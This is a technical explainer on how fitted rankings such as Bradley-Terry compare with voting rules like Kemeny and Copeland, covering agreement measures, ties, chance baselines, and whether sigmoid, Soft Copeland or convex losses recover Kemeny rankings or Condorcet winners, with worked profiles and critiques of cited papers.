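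Repeated judgements are better for separating noise from lasting inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* examines repeated choices by seven open-weight models on four tasks. In nearly all cases, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than one noisy ordering could explain, and significant inconsistency remained even when the prompt and the order of presentation were fixed. In a test based on self-driving car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

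The paper's explanation resembles Condorcet's. A model may follow one of several consistent orderings each time it answers, and pooling its answers can then produce a cycle, just as pooling voters' rankings can. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single one. But the extra orderings need not represent competing values. Even when the question was which of two US cities had more people, which has only one correct answer, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across the models.

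## How is agreement between a fitted ranking and a voting rule measured?

Common measures of agreement can conflict because a fitted ranking can have the same winner as a voting rule but differ from much of its ranking, or be close to its ranking but have a different winner. The table applies three of these measures to the balanced Bradley-Terry fits from earlier sections. The normalised Kendall distance is the fraction of pairs that two rankings order differently. The cost gap is the number of extra disagreements per voter compared with a Kemeny ranking, and the last column gives the expected gap for a random ranking.

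| Profile | Bradley-Terry order | Kemeny ranking | Same winner? | Normalised Kendall distance | Cost gap per voter | Expected gap of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-voter | A > C > B | C > A > B | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Near-tie (e = 0.05) | B > A > C | A > B > C | No | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Cyclic | A > C > B | A > B > C | Yes | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

In every row, the two rankings differ on one of the three pairs, but they share a winner only in the cyclic profile. The near-tie fit has half the cost gap of the other two.

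### Matching the winner

The winner match rate is the share of datasets in which the item with the highest fitted score is also the voting rule's winner. It suits a developer who will use only the top item. It does not measure agreement below first place, and it counts every mismatch equally, whether the item with the highest fitted score lost the vote narrowly or by a wide margin.

The agreement rate also depends on which winner the analyst looks for and which datasets the analyst includes. Lanctot and colleagues report a "Condorcet match proportion", which covers only profiles that have a Condorcet winner. An and colleagues report agreement with the Copeland winner, which every profile has. The three fits in the table match zero of two Condorcet winners and one of three Kemeny winners. They match one of three Copeland winners if any item in the cyclic profile's three-way tie counts as correct,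 and none otherwise.

### Counting pairs

For m items, the raw Kendall distance runs from 0 to m(m − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs and the distance between a ranking and its reverse. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised distance. Kendall's tau coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Without ties, this gives

τ = 1 − 2 × (normalised Kendall distance)

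The correlations of 82.1% and 86.3% that Xu and colleagues found with Chatbot Arena's ranking therefore correspond to distances of about 0.09 and 0.07.

Kendall distance weights all pairs equally, wherever they stand in the ranking. With ten items, swapping the top two changes the winner but gives a distance of 1/45, or 0.02. Keeping the winner and reversing the other nine items gives 36/45, or 0.80. A method can therefore have a low average distance and still regularly miss the winner. The distance also doesn't depend on margins, so overruling a unanimous preference adds as much to it as overruling a 51% majority.

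In simulations where the true ratings are known, Lanctot and colleagues also measure the average gap in true rating between misordered items. This shows whether the mistakes involve items with similar ratings. The average doesn't reflect the number of mistakes, so a ranking with one serious error can look worse than a ranking with twenty small ones.

### Positions and the top of the list

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, so all three fits in the table have a footrule of 2, out of a maximum of 4 for three items. If K is the raw Kendall distance and F the footrule, Diaconis and Graham proved that

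K ≤ F ≤ 2K

*A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group* gives Diaconis and Graham's stronger lower bound, K + X ≤ F, where X is the smallest number of swaps, each between any two items, that turns one ranking into the other. F equals 2K exactly when no three items appear in fully reversed order.

The footrule is useful when an item's place matters in itself, but it can give the same value to rankings that have different Kendall distances. Compared with A > B > C, the ranking B > C > A has K = 2 and the full reversal, C > B > A, has K = 3, but both have F = 4, the maximum.

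Neither measure distinguishes a swap at the top from a swap at the bottom. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add position and item weights to both measures and show that a variant of the Diaconis-Graham inequality still holds. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) gives swaps at the top more weight by also counting larger sets of items whose top choice differs between the rankings. Three items form four sets to compare, three pairs and one triple. The five-voter and near-tie fits each disagree with the Kemeny ranking on one pair and the triple, while the cyclic fit disagrees on only one pair.

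*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) compares just the first k places, which suits a leaderboard whose readers look only at the top ten. Top-weighted results depend on the weights or the cut-off, so they are more convincing if the analyst chose them in advance.

### The Kemeny cost gap

The cost gap is a ranking's Kemeny cost minus the lowest possible cost. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, splits the cost of any ranking into two parts:

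cost = unavoidable disagreements + margins of the majorities it overrules

Here a pair's margin is the difference in votes between its two options. However we order a pair, the number of voters who disagree is at least the number on its smaller side. The unavoidable part of the disagreement is the sum of these smaller numbers over all pairs.

In the twenty-voter cyclic profile, the minorities in the three pairwise comparisons have 4, 8 and 9 voters, for a total of 21. The Bradley-Terry order overrules two majorities, with margins of 4 and 2 votes, which raises the total to 27. The Kemeny ranking overrules only the majority with a margin of 2, for a total of 23. The gap is 4 votes, or 0.20 per voter.

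The gap can favor a different ranking than Kendall distance does. In this profile, C > A > B differs from the Kemeny ranking on two pairs but adds only 0.10 disagreements per voter, while the Bradley-Terry order differs on one pair and adds 0.20. C > A > B is therefore the better ranking if the aim is to keep disagreement with voters low.

The gap is a poor guide if missing a narrow winner matters, because in the near-tie profile it shrinks to zero along with A's lead. The gap also tends to grow with the number of items. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the increase in the chance that a random voter disagrees with the ranking on a random pair. This increase is 0.07, 0.03 and 0.07 for the three fits.

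Lanctot and colleagues also measure a ranking's average Kendall distance to game results held back from training. This is the Kemeny score per vote on new data. Its lowest possible value is usually above zero, because even the best ranking misorders some pairs when the results of different games conflict. In a seven-player game, a random ranking would misorder 10.5 of the 21 pairs on average.

### Several optimal rankings

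Any two of the symmetric cycle's three Kemeny rankings differ on two of the three pairs, a distance of 0.67. Suppose a program returns A > B > C as the reference. A method that returns the equally good ranking B > C > A then gets a larger distance (0.67) than one that returns A > C > B (0.33), which is not optimal. Choosing one of the three optimal rankings at random would give an average distance of 0.44, hardly better than the 0.50 expected by chance.

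George and Dimitrakakis use this cycle to show how much one missing pair can matter. They take A > B > C as the reference, then suppose that nobody has compared B with C and set the share preferring B to C to one half. They report that the Kemeny ranking becomes C > B > A, the full reversal. But C > A > B has a lower cost on the altered table, 1.17 per voter against 1.50. Its distance from the reference is 0.67, but it is also one of the three optimal rankings for the complete data, so leaving out the pair did not produce a worse ranking for the voters.

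One remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest optimal ranking. In the symmetric cycle, this distance is 0 for the three optimal rankings and 0.33 for the other three. Measuring it requires a list of every optimal ranking, which can be very long. Madarasi notes that with only two voters, every order that respects the pairs they agree on is optimal. If the two rank ten items in opposite orders, all 3,628,800 rankings are optimal, so every method has a distance of 0.

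The cost gap can be computed without listing every optimal ranking, because they all have the same cost. An and colleagues instead report the distance to "the" Kemeny-optimal ranking, including for cyclic preferences, and give no rule for choosing one when there are several. If any of those cases had more than one optimal ranking, the reported distance depends partly on which one their program returned.

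### Ties

A Bradley-Terry fit to the symmetric cycle gives all three items the same score, so the fitted ranking depends on how the program orders ties. Alphabetical order gives A > B > C. If the search for a Kemeny ranking also works alphabetically and keeps the first optimum it finds, it returns the same ranking, and the distance is 0. If the program lists tied items in reverse, the fitted ranking is C > B > A and the distance is 1. An optimiser may also stop with the scores of tied items a millionth apart, so the analyst needs a tolerance below which differences in score count as ties.

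Tied Copeland winners create the same problem. In the cyclic profile, the Bradley-Terry fit counts as correct if the alphabetically first winner is chosen and wrong if the last is chosen. Giving a credit of 1/k for matching any of k tied winners removes this dependence on names. The cyclic fit then gets 1/3, no better than a random guess. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the half-win version of Copeland's rule for ties in single contests.

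Fagin and several co-authors built ties into the distance itself. Their work, which includes *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, charges each pair of items as follows:

- 0 if both rankings put the pair in the same order, or both tie it
- 1 if they put the pair in opposite orders
- p if one ranking ties the pair and the other does not

*Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) recounts their result that this is a metric when p is between 0.5 and 1. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Going from A > B to a tie and then to B > A costs 2p, while going directly costs 1, so p must be at least 0.5. With p = 0, a ranking that ties everything would be at distance 0 from every other ranking.

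*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses p = 0.5, which is the average result of breaking a tie with a coin flip when only one ranking ties the pair. The tied fit to the symmetric cycle is then at distance 0.50 from each of the three Kemeny rankings. Any strict ranking is also at distance 0.50 from Copeland's three-way tie in the cyclic profile, so a fit without tied scores can't get any closer there.

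Other versions use the strict orders compatible with a tied ranking. *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) describes a nearest-neighbour version, which uses the closest compatible orders, and a Hausdorff version, which uses the worst case. Between a three-way tie and A > B > C, the normalised distance is 0 for the nearest-neighbour version, 0.50 for the version with p = 0.5, and 1 for the Hausdorff version. A published distance that involves ties is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how it handled them.

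When a ranking has ties, tau also can't be calculated from the share of misordered pairs alone, and that share can be low simply because most pairs are tied. In Kline and colleagues' preferred grading of employers, the expected share of misordered pairs is 5.2%. Without ties, that would mean a tau of 0.90, but the expected tau is 0.32. The two figures imply that the grades order about 37% of pairs correctly and tie about 58%.

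### What chance would give

A random ranking orders each pair correctly half the time, so its expected normalised Kendall distance is 0.50 and its expected tau is 0. Its expected footrule is (m² − 1)/3, about two thirds of the maximum, so 0.50 on a normalised footrule scale is better than chance. The top item of a random ranking matches a unique winner with probability 1/m, or 20% for five items and 11% for nine.

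Averages don't show how easily a short list can produce a good result by chance. With three items, half of all random rankings are within 0.33 of any given ranking, so the distances in the opening table would be weak evidence of agreement on their own. With ten items, only about 2% of random rankings are less than 0.25 from a given ranking.

The cost gap expected by chance depends on the profile. A random ranking has an expected cost of m(m − 1)/4 per voter, or 1.50 with three items. Subtracting the optimal costs of 0.80, 1.00 and 1.15 gives the random gaps in the last column of the table. The Bradley-Terry gap is 29% of the random gap in the five-voter profile, 20% in the near-tie profile and 57% in the cyclic profile. The cyclic fit does worst relative to chance, although it is the only one with the right winner.

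### Why exact comparison stops at small sets

The simplest way to find a Kemeny ranking is to try every order. There are 6 orders of three items, 3.6 million of ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of twenty. Algorithms that build the answer from subsets of the items reduce the work to roughly 2^m steps for m items, so each new item still doubles it. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with the 1989 proof that the problem is NP-complete. Lanctot and colleagues had 12,680 preference profiles but computed exact Kemeny rankings only for those with at most ten items.

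Madarasi proves that the problem remains NP-complete with just three voters, even if they split two to one on every pair. Checking whether a given ranking is optimal is also hard, so an analyst cannot always quickly confirm that a Bradley-Terry order has a cost gap of zero.

These results concern the worst case. The Kemeny ranking is easy to compute for many profiles, because sorting the items by majority wins produces it when there are no ties or majority cycles.

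Even when there are cycles among many items, the analyst can add up the margins that a fitted ranking reverses. By the cost formula, this total is an upper limit on the gap. For the cyclic fit, the total is 0.30 per voter and the true gap is 0.20.

Another option is to compute the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the votes, which is much easier because it only requires assigning items to places. By the Diaconis-Graham inequality, this ranking's total Kendall tau distance to the votes is at most twice that of the Kemeny ranking. That bound is too loose for judging a fit, because in the near-tie profile it is 2.00 per voter, while a random ranking averages 1.50.

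## Can a different pairwise loss recover the Kemeny ranking or the Copeland winner?

Replacing the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry loss with a sigmoid gives a loss that the Kemeny ranking minimises. The new loss is no longer convex, so an optimiser may miss the minimum. An and colleagues also designed a loss for Copeland's rule, but it leads to the Kemeny ranking under some settings and to the Borda order under others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. Identifying the rule a loss implements requires summing the loss over all the comparisons, because many losses give the same result on a single pair.

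### The sigmoid loss

For each comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss adds −log p, where p is the probability that the scores give to the observed result. The sigmoid loss adds 1 − p:

S(r) = Σ w_ij · σ(−(r_i − r_j) / t), summed over all ordered pairs

The temperature t is a positive number that sets how wide a score gap must be to count as decisive. This loss is the main one in Lanctot and colleagues' ranking method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, and An and colleagues call the loss Soft Kemeny. The table shows how much one comparison adds to each loss when t = 1.

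| Winner's score minus loser's | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The logistic and sigmoid losses are much the same for results that agree with the scores, but differ for results that contradict them. As the score gap widens, the logistic loss for a contradicting result keeps growing, whereas the sigmoid loss never exceeds 1. A vote against the fitted order therefore adds about 1 to the sigmoid loss however far apart the items are, as it does to the Kemeny cost.

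The sigmoid loss changes what the scores mean. The logistic loss on a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share of wins. If i beats j in 60% of comparisons, the average sigmoid loss is 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(−gap/t), which keeps falling towards 0.4 as the gap between their scores widens. The scores therefore no longer estimate how often i wins, and Lanctot and colleagues use them only to rank the items.

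### Why the lowest value is the Kemeny cost

The sum of these terms has an exact interpretation. Suppose we draw a random ranking item by item from the Luce model, also called the Plackett-Luce model, with weight e^(r_i/t) for item i. To find the chance that j ends up above i, we need only look at the first draw that picks one of the two. On that draw, the odds of j against i are e^(r_j/t) to e^(r_i/t), so

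P(j above i) = σ((r_j − r_i) / t)

This is exactly what the sigmoid loss adds for a win of i over j. That win counts as one disagreement if the random ranking puts j above i, and as none otherwise. Summing over all comparisons gives

S(r) = the expected Kemeny cost of a ranking drawn from the Plackett-Luce model with scores r/t

S(r) is an average of Kemeny costs, so it is never below the cost of the best ranking. It can come as close to that cost as we like, because if we put the scores in the order of a Kemeny ranking and make all the gaps between them large enough, the random ranking is almost certain to be that ranking.

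The five-voter profile, with t = 1, shows this happening:

| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied | 7.50 |
| 0.31 | −1.24 | 0 | A > C > B | 5.68 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | A > C > B | 5.00 |
| 0 | −5 | 5 | C > A > B | 4.04 |
| 0 | −10 | 10 | C > A > B | 4.00 |

The second row shows the Bradley-Terry scores, which rank A > C > B. Scaling them up moves the loss towards 5, the Kemeny cost of that ranking. Scores in the order C > A > B can bring the loss close to 4, the lowest cost of any ranking. The last entry is slightly above 4 before rounding. Finite scores can't reach the lowest cost unless every ranking has the same cost, because the Plackett-Luce model gives every ranking some probability.

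An optimiser can recover a Kemeny ranking without reaching the loss's lower limit. Sorting the scores gives the most probable ranking under the model, and with m items its probability is at least 1/m!. If that ranking is not a Kemeny ranking, it disagrees with at least one more pairwise vote than a Kemeny ranking does, so the loss is at least 1/m! above its lower limit. Any scores that bring the loss closer than that must sort into a Kemeny ranking. For three items, the loss needs to be less than a sixth of a vote above the limit.

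When the scores are unrestricted, the temperature doesn't affect this result, because S depends only on the ratios r_i/t, and halving t is the same as doubling every score. An and colleagues prove their version by lowering t towards zero. They show that the average loss at fixed scores approaches the rate of disagreement, and that any limit of the best-fitting models ranks the items as well as the model class allows. Their proof assumes that a best fit exists at each temperature and that no two compared items have equal scores. There is usually no best fit when the scores are unrestricted, so their theorem requires a bound or some other restriction that the Plackett-Luce argument doesn't need.

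Unequal comparison counts also matter less than they do for Bradley-Terry. The sigmoid loss counts every comparison once, so a pair with more comparisons has more weight in the Kemeny cost. But if every pair is compared, no pair is tied, and the majorities form a ranking, that ranking has the lowest cost under any weights because it overrules no majority. The near-tie profile therefore gives A > B > C however often each pair is compared, provided none is missing. If A and B are never compared, every ranking with both above C ties for the lowest cost, so the sigmoid loss does not determine their order, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first.

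### The theorem on Condorcet winners

The slope of the sigmoid loss shows what happens to a Condorcet winner. Collecting the terms that involve item i gives

∂S/∂r_i = −(1/t) · Σ (w_ij − w_ji) · σ′((r_i − r_j) / t), summed over all j other than i

where σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) is the slope of the logistic function and is always positive. For a Condorcet winner, every w_ij − w_ji is positive. Raising its score therefore lowers the loss, whatever the other scores are.

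Lanctot and colleagues prove a version of this for bounded scores. If every score must lie between a minimum and a maximum, any scores that minimize the loss give a Condorcet winner the maximum. The bounds are necessary because without them the loss would keep falling as the winner's score rose.

The theorem allows other candidates to share the maximum score with the winner, as Lanctot and colleagues note in their appendix. For example, in the near-tie profile with e = 0.05, t = 1 and scores between 0 and 3, the best fit puts both A and B at 3 and C at 0. Raising B's score lowers the loss on B's contest with C and raises it on B's contest with A. B's lead over C is eight times A's lead over B, and in this narrow range the decrease in loss outweighs the increase all the way up to the bound.

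A score range wider than about 3.4 separates A from B. With scores from 0 to 100, the range that Lanctot and colleagues use by default, the best fit puts A at 100, B at 51 and C at 0. In general, the 1/m! bound above implies that a Condorcet winner cannot tie with a rival if the range is wide enough to bring the loss that close to its lower limit. The theorem doesn't cover the order below first place, which depends on the same condition.

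### Finding the minimum

Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so an optimiser can follow the slope downhill without getting stuck at a worse one. The sigmoid loss is not convex, so the optimiser may get stuck, and in several places its slope is a poor guide to the global minimum.

Lanctot and colleagues' gradient descent begins with equal scores, where σ′ is 1/4 for every pair, so the slope for each item is proportional to its total wins minus its total losses. On balanced data, the first step therefore moves the items into the Borda order. In the five-voter profile, A rises fastest because it has 7 wins and 3 losses, while C has 6 and 4. With t = 1, C starts to gain on A only after B has fallen roughly 1.8 below both, when the contests with B contribute much less to the slope. A run that stops too early returns the same order as Bradley-Terry.

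In the symmetric cycle, the slope of the loss is exactly zero for every item when all scores are equal. Gradient descent on the full data never leaves this point, even though its loss for the three voters is 4.5, above the Kemeny cost of 4. Using a random batch of votes at each step, as Lanctot and colleagues usually do, moves the scores away from it.

An optimiser using the sigmoid loss may also stay in a bad order for a very long time if the scores are widely separated. An and colleagues point out that a step on this loss always moves a pair towards its observed result, and that the slope vanishes for pairs the scores already order correctly by a wide margin. But σ′ is symmetric, so the slope vanishes just as fast for pairs ordered wrongly by a wide margin. With t = 1 and a wrong gap of 10, the slope is about 0.00005, compared with almost 1 for the logistic loss.

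Lanctot and colleagues offer a second method, sigmoidal programming, which repeatedly divides the range of possible scores and discards the parts that cannot contain the minimum. It finds scores whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of score gaps. Some such difficulty is unavoidable, because sorting by scores whose loss is close enough to the minimum gives a Kemeny ranking. A method that always found such scores quickly would therefore also find a Kemeny ranking quickly.

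### Why a convex loss cannot do the same

No convex replacement for the sigmoid can always recover the Kemeny ranking unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) explain why in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*. They ask when minimising a substitute loss also minimises pairwise disagreement, defined as a sum of penalties for misordered pairs. If the penalties are comparison counts, this sum is the Kemeny objective, which is NP-hard to minimise. Standard methods can minimise most convex functions efficiently to high accuracy, so a convex loss that always led to the right ranking would provide a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) reaches the same conclusion by noting that the problem is equivalent to finding the lowest-weight set of preferences to overrule so that no cycle remains.

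This argument concerns the hardest cases, which contain cycles. Duchi and colleagues show that a convex loss can fail even when the majorities form a ranking and meet a strict condition that they call low noise. Under this condition, whenever i leads j and j leads k, i's lead over k is at least the sum of the other two leads.

Scaled to 100 comparisons, one of their examples is:

- A beat B in all 25 of their comparisons.
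- B beat C in their only comparison.
- A beat C in 50 of their 74 comparisons.

A leads C by 26 wins, which equals 25 + 1, so the data meet the condition. The majority order is A > B > C, but the Bradley-Terry scores are 0.79 for A, 0 for C and −2.47 for B, which puts C above B. B's 25 losses to A push its score down, and its one win over C is too little to pull C's score below B's. Duchi and colleagues prove that every convex function of the score gap fails on data of this kind.

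The example depends on very unequal counts. On balanced data, the low-noise condition is stronger than strong stochastic transitivity, so the Bradley-Terry fit would return the majority order. The five-voter profile shows that no other convex loss can always find a Condorcet winner, even on balanced data.

Suppose each comparison adds φ(d) to the loss, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and φ is a smooth convex function that slopes downwards at zero. Let g(d) = −φ′(d) and s = g(0), which is positive. Because φ is convex, g never increases as d grows. Suppose the total loss had a minimum with C alone in first place, its score x above A's and z above B's.

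- C has three wins and two losses against each rival. For its derivative to be zero, 3g(x) + 3g(z) must equal 2g(−x) + 2g(−z), which is at least 4s. Since g(x) is at most s, g(z) must be at least s/3.
- A has five wins over B, two over C and three losses to C. For its derivative to be zero, 5g(z − x) must equal 3g(x) − 2g(−x), which is at most 3s − 2s = s. So g(z − x) is at most s/5.

But g(z − x) must be at least as large as g(z) because z − x is smaller than z, whereas s/5 is less than s/3. This is a contradiction, so no such minimum exists. Every loss of this kind either ranks another item first or ties another item with C, even though the majorities contain no cycle and checking six orders is enough to find the Kemeny ranking.

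Duchi and colleagues do find a convex loss that works on all low-noise data. It replaces the curve with a straight line and adds a penalty to keep the scores finite:

Σ w_ij · (r_j − r_i) + ν · Σ ρ(r_i)

Here ρ is a strictly convex function that grows faster than any straight line, such as r², and ν > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ′(r_i) = (total wins − total losses of item i) / ν, so the fit orders the items by total wins minus total losses. In the 100-comparison example, the differences are 51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C, so the order is correct. But on balanced data this is the Borda order again, and it puts A first in the five-voter profile. The linear loss follows the majorities if and only if the winner of each contest also has the larger difference between total wins and total losses. Low noise is one condition that guarantees this.

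### The Fenchel-Young loss

The convex Fenchel-Young loss, which Lanctot and colleagues also use, leads to the Bradley-Terry order on complete ballots. If we add its Gumbel noise, at scale t, to the scores and sort the results, we get the same random Plackett-Luce ranking that underlies the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss measures how often this ranking disagrees with the voters about a pair, whereas the Fenchel-Young loss is lowest when each item's average position in the random ranking equals its average position on the ballots.

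If the top position counts as 0, the average ballot positions in the five-voter profile are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for C and 1.6 for B. A must also have the best average position under the noise, so it needs the highest score. The two voters who prefer A to C place C two positions lower, while the three who prefer C to A place A only one position lower. A is therefore ahead of C by a total of four positions on the first two ballots and behind by three on the others, even though more voters prefer C.

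The Fenchel-Young loss matches Bradley-Terry even more closely when every ballot contains only two items. The winner's average position under the noise is then the probability that the noise reverses the pair, and the gradient is the same as for the logistic loss, so the Fenchel-Young loss offers nothing new on purely pairwise data.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore recommend the sigmoid loss to users who care about Condorcet winners or closeness to the Kemeny ranking, and the Fenchel-Young loss to users who care more about guaranteed convergence. Judging by the five-voter profile, users who choose between these losses are choosing between two voting rules as well as two optimisers.

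### Soft Copeland on one pair

An and colleagues' Soft Copeland loss starts from the idea that Copeland's rule records only who wins a contest. For a comparison whose winner has a score x above the loser's, the loss is

−s(x) + (λ/2) · x², where s(x) = tanh[β · (σ(x/t) − 1/2)]

Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so s(x) is positive when the scores agree with the result and negative when they do not. The parameter β sets how sharply s changes around zero, and the term with λ penalises wide gaps so that a minimum exists at finite scores. When β is small, tanh(y) is close to y, so s(x) is close to β · (σ(x/t) − 1/2). Soft Copeland is then approximately β times the Soft Kemeny loss, apart from the penalty and a constant.

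Their first theorem concerns one pair of items judged many times. If item i wins more than half of the judgments, every minimum of the average loss gives i the higher score, and the gap between the scores grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero. If the pair splits evenly, the scores are equal. The theorem is correct, but the logistic loss also follows the majority on a single pair, and it still follows Borda's rule once the same scores must fit several pairs. Copeland's, Borda's and Kemeny's rules all choose the majority winner when there are only two items, so a result about one pair cannot show which of them a loss follows.

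An and colleagues also state that the loss for a correct result always falls as the gap grows, as long as the gap is below β/(4tλ). This is false for some settings. With β = 4, t = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, but at a gap of 1.5 the loss is already rising at a rate of about 0.59. Their proof treats the maximum slope of s, which occurs only at zero, as if it applied at every gap.

### Whose wins does the second theorem count?

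An and colleagues define a soft Copeland score for each item i as the average of s(r_i − r_j) over its opponents j. They prove in their second theorem that as β grows, this average approaches the share of opponents that i beats minus the share that beat it.

The theorem counts item i as beating j if the learned score r_i is greater than r_j, regardless of the voters' preferences. The highest-scoring item therefore beats all the others automatically, and the theorem holds for any set of distinct scores, including random ones. With the Bradley-Terry scores for the five-voter profile, A wins both its contests by this count, although C is the voters' Copeland winner. To show that the loss implements Copeland's rule, An and colleagues would need to show that minimising it leads to scores in the order of the voters' majority wins. Their theorem keeps the scores fixed, so it does not address this.

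### What minimising Soft Copeland gives

To find out what minimising the loss does, we can add it up over all comparisons and make s as sharp as possible. As β grows, s(x) approaches 1 for any positive gap and −1 for any negative one. Even tiny gaps then count in full, so the scores can stay close together and the penalty becomes negligible. Each comparison adds −1 if the fitted order agrees with it and 1 if it does not. With N comparisons in total, the summed loss is

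2 × (Kemeny cost) − N

The sharp limit of Soft Copeland is therefore Kemeny's objective, and its best order is a Kemeny ranking.

Kemeny and Copeland both choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so only a profile without one can show them choosing differently. They do so on the following profile of four items and twenty voters. Eight voters rank D first, then A, then B and C. Six rank A first, then B and C, then D. Five rank B and C first, then D, then A. One ranks D first, then B and C, then A. B and C are next to each other on every ballot, and B is above C on twelve of them.

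| Item | Beats | Majority contests won | Borda score | Place in the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C, each 14–6 | 2 | 1.70 | 2 |
| B | C 12–8, D 11–9 | 2 | 1.45 | 3 |
| C | D 11–9 | 1 | 1.25 | 4 |
| D | A 14–6 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 |

The Copeland winners are A and B. The only Kemeny ranking is D > A > B > C, because it overrules just the two narrow majorities against D. Its Kemeny cost is 48, while A > B > C > D, which overrules D's large majority over A, has a cost of 52. There are 120 comparisons, so the sharp Soft Copeland loss is −24 for the Kemeny ranking and −16 for the other. Minimizing this loss therefore puts D first, although D wins only one contest. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts A, a Copeland winner, first in this example.

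A strong penalty has a different effect. When λ is large, all the scores stay near zero, where s(x) is almost a straight line with slope β/(4t). Replacing s by that line turns the problem into a version of Duchi and colleagues' linear loss. On balanced data with m items and scores that sum to zero, the solution is approximately

r_i = (β / (4tλ)) · (2B_i − (m − 1)) / m

Apart from the factor in front, this is the least-squares score, which ranks the items in Borda order. If no two Borda scores are equal, any large enough λ produces this order.

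Between these extremes, the result depends on the settings. In the five-voter profile with β = 4 and t = 1, A and C have equal scores when λ is about 0.37, with A first above that value and C first below it. An and colleagues present the penalty as a small technical term that gives the loss a minimum, and say that weight decay or early stopping can do the same in practice. But in this example, the penalty's strength determines whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner comes first. A developer who used the loss would have to report λ, β and t for others to know which voting rule it followed.

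### What a sum over votes can express

In its sharp limit, Soft Copeland's loss depends only on the fitted order, so it must reduce to Kemeny's objective. Any such pairwise loss adds a value a for each comparison whose result agrees with the order and a larger value b for each one that disagrees. Over N comparisons, the total is aN + (b − a) × (Kemeny cost), so the ranking with the lowest total is always a Kemeny ranking.

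A loss could also compare the fitted ranking with a voter's whole ballot. Adding up squared differences in position, for example, gives the Borda order. In the five-voter profile, the total is 10 for A > C > B and 12 for C > A > B. Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1978) shows how far this wider class can go. They study rules that turn the voters' rankings into one or more selected rankings, without regard to who cast which ballot, and prove that Kemeny's rule is the only one with three properties:

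- **Neutrality:** renaming the items renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups of voters have some selected rankings in common, the combined group selects exactly those common rankings.
- **The Condorcet property:** a selected ranking never puts j directly above i if a majority prefers i to j. If the two tie, swapping them when they are neighbours gives another selected ranking.

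Any rule that minimises a sum of losses over voters has the second property. If one ranking is best for each of two groups of voters, it has the lowest possible total for the combined group, and another ranking can match that total only if it is also best for both groups. So if a loss adds up over voters, depends only on the ranking and treats all items alike, minimising it either selects exactly the Kemeny rankings on every profile or breaks the Condorcet property on some profile. Minimising squared position differences breaks it in the five-voter profile by putting A directly above C.

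Copeland's rule fails the consistency test, so no loss of this kind can reproduce it. In the four-item profile, A and B have equal Copeland scores, as do C and D, which leaves four possible Copeland rankings. A single added voter who ranks A > B > C > D has that same order as their Copeland ranking. It is also one of the four, so consistency requires the combined group to select it alone. But one ballot does not reverse any of the majorities, so the same four rankings remain tied.

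The theorem does not cover losses that depend on the size of the score gaps, such as the logistic loss or Soft Copeland with a finite β. It gives no reason to expect them to follow Copeland's rule either.

The table of properties in An and colleagues' paper appears to contain a mistake. It lists Kemeny's rule and Soft Kemeny as satisfying the Condorcet winner criterion but failing the "majority winner" criterion. Under the second criterion in its usual sense, an item that more than half of voters rank first must win. Such an item beats every other by majority, so it is a Condorcet winner, and any rule that meets the first criterion must meet the second. In the five-voter profile, for example, three voters rank C first, and the Kemeny ranking puts C at the top. Lanctot and colleagues also list the majority criterion among the properties that Kemeny's rule satisfies.

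### Combining votes before applying the loss

Copeland's rule is easy to compute because it needs only a count of majority wins. A pairwise loss has trouble recovering the Copeland winner because it is summed over separate judgements. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) respond to their own negative results by applying the loss to summaries of k judgements on the same question. A summary can be a table of average preferences or a list of item scores, for example. They then average the loss over all possible groups of k judgements and let k grow with the size of the dataset.

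This does not make the Kemeny problem any easier, because the ranking must still be found from the table of average preferences. It does help when sorting a list of numbers gives the best ranking. Duchi and colleagues show that suitable convex losses recover the right order for several measures of search quality that weight the top results more heavily, and that their procedure converges to that order under mild conditions.

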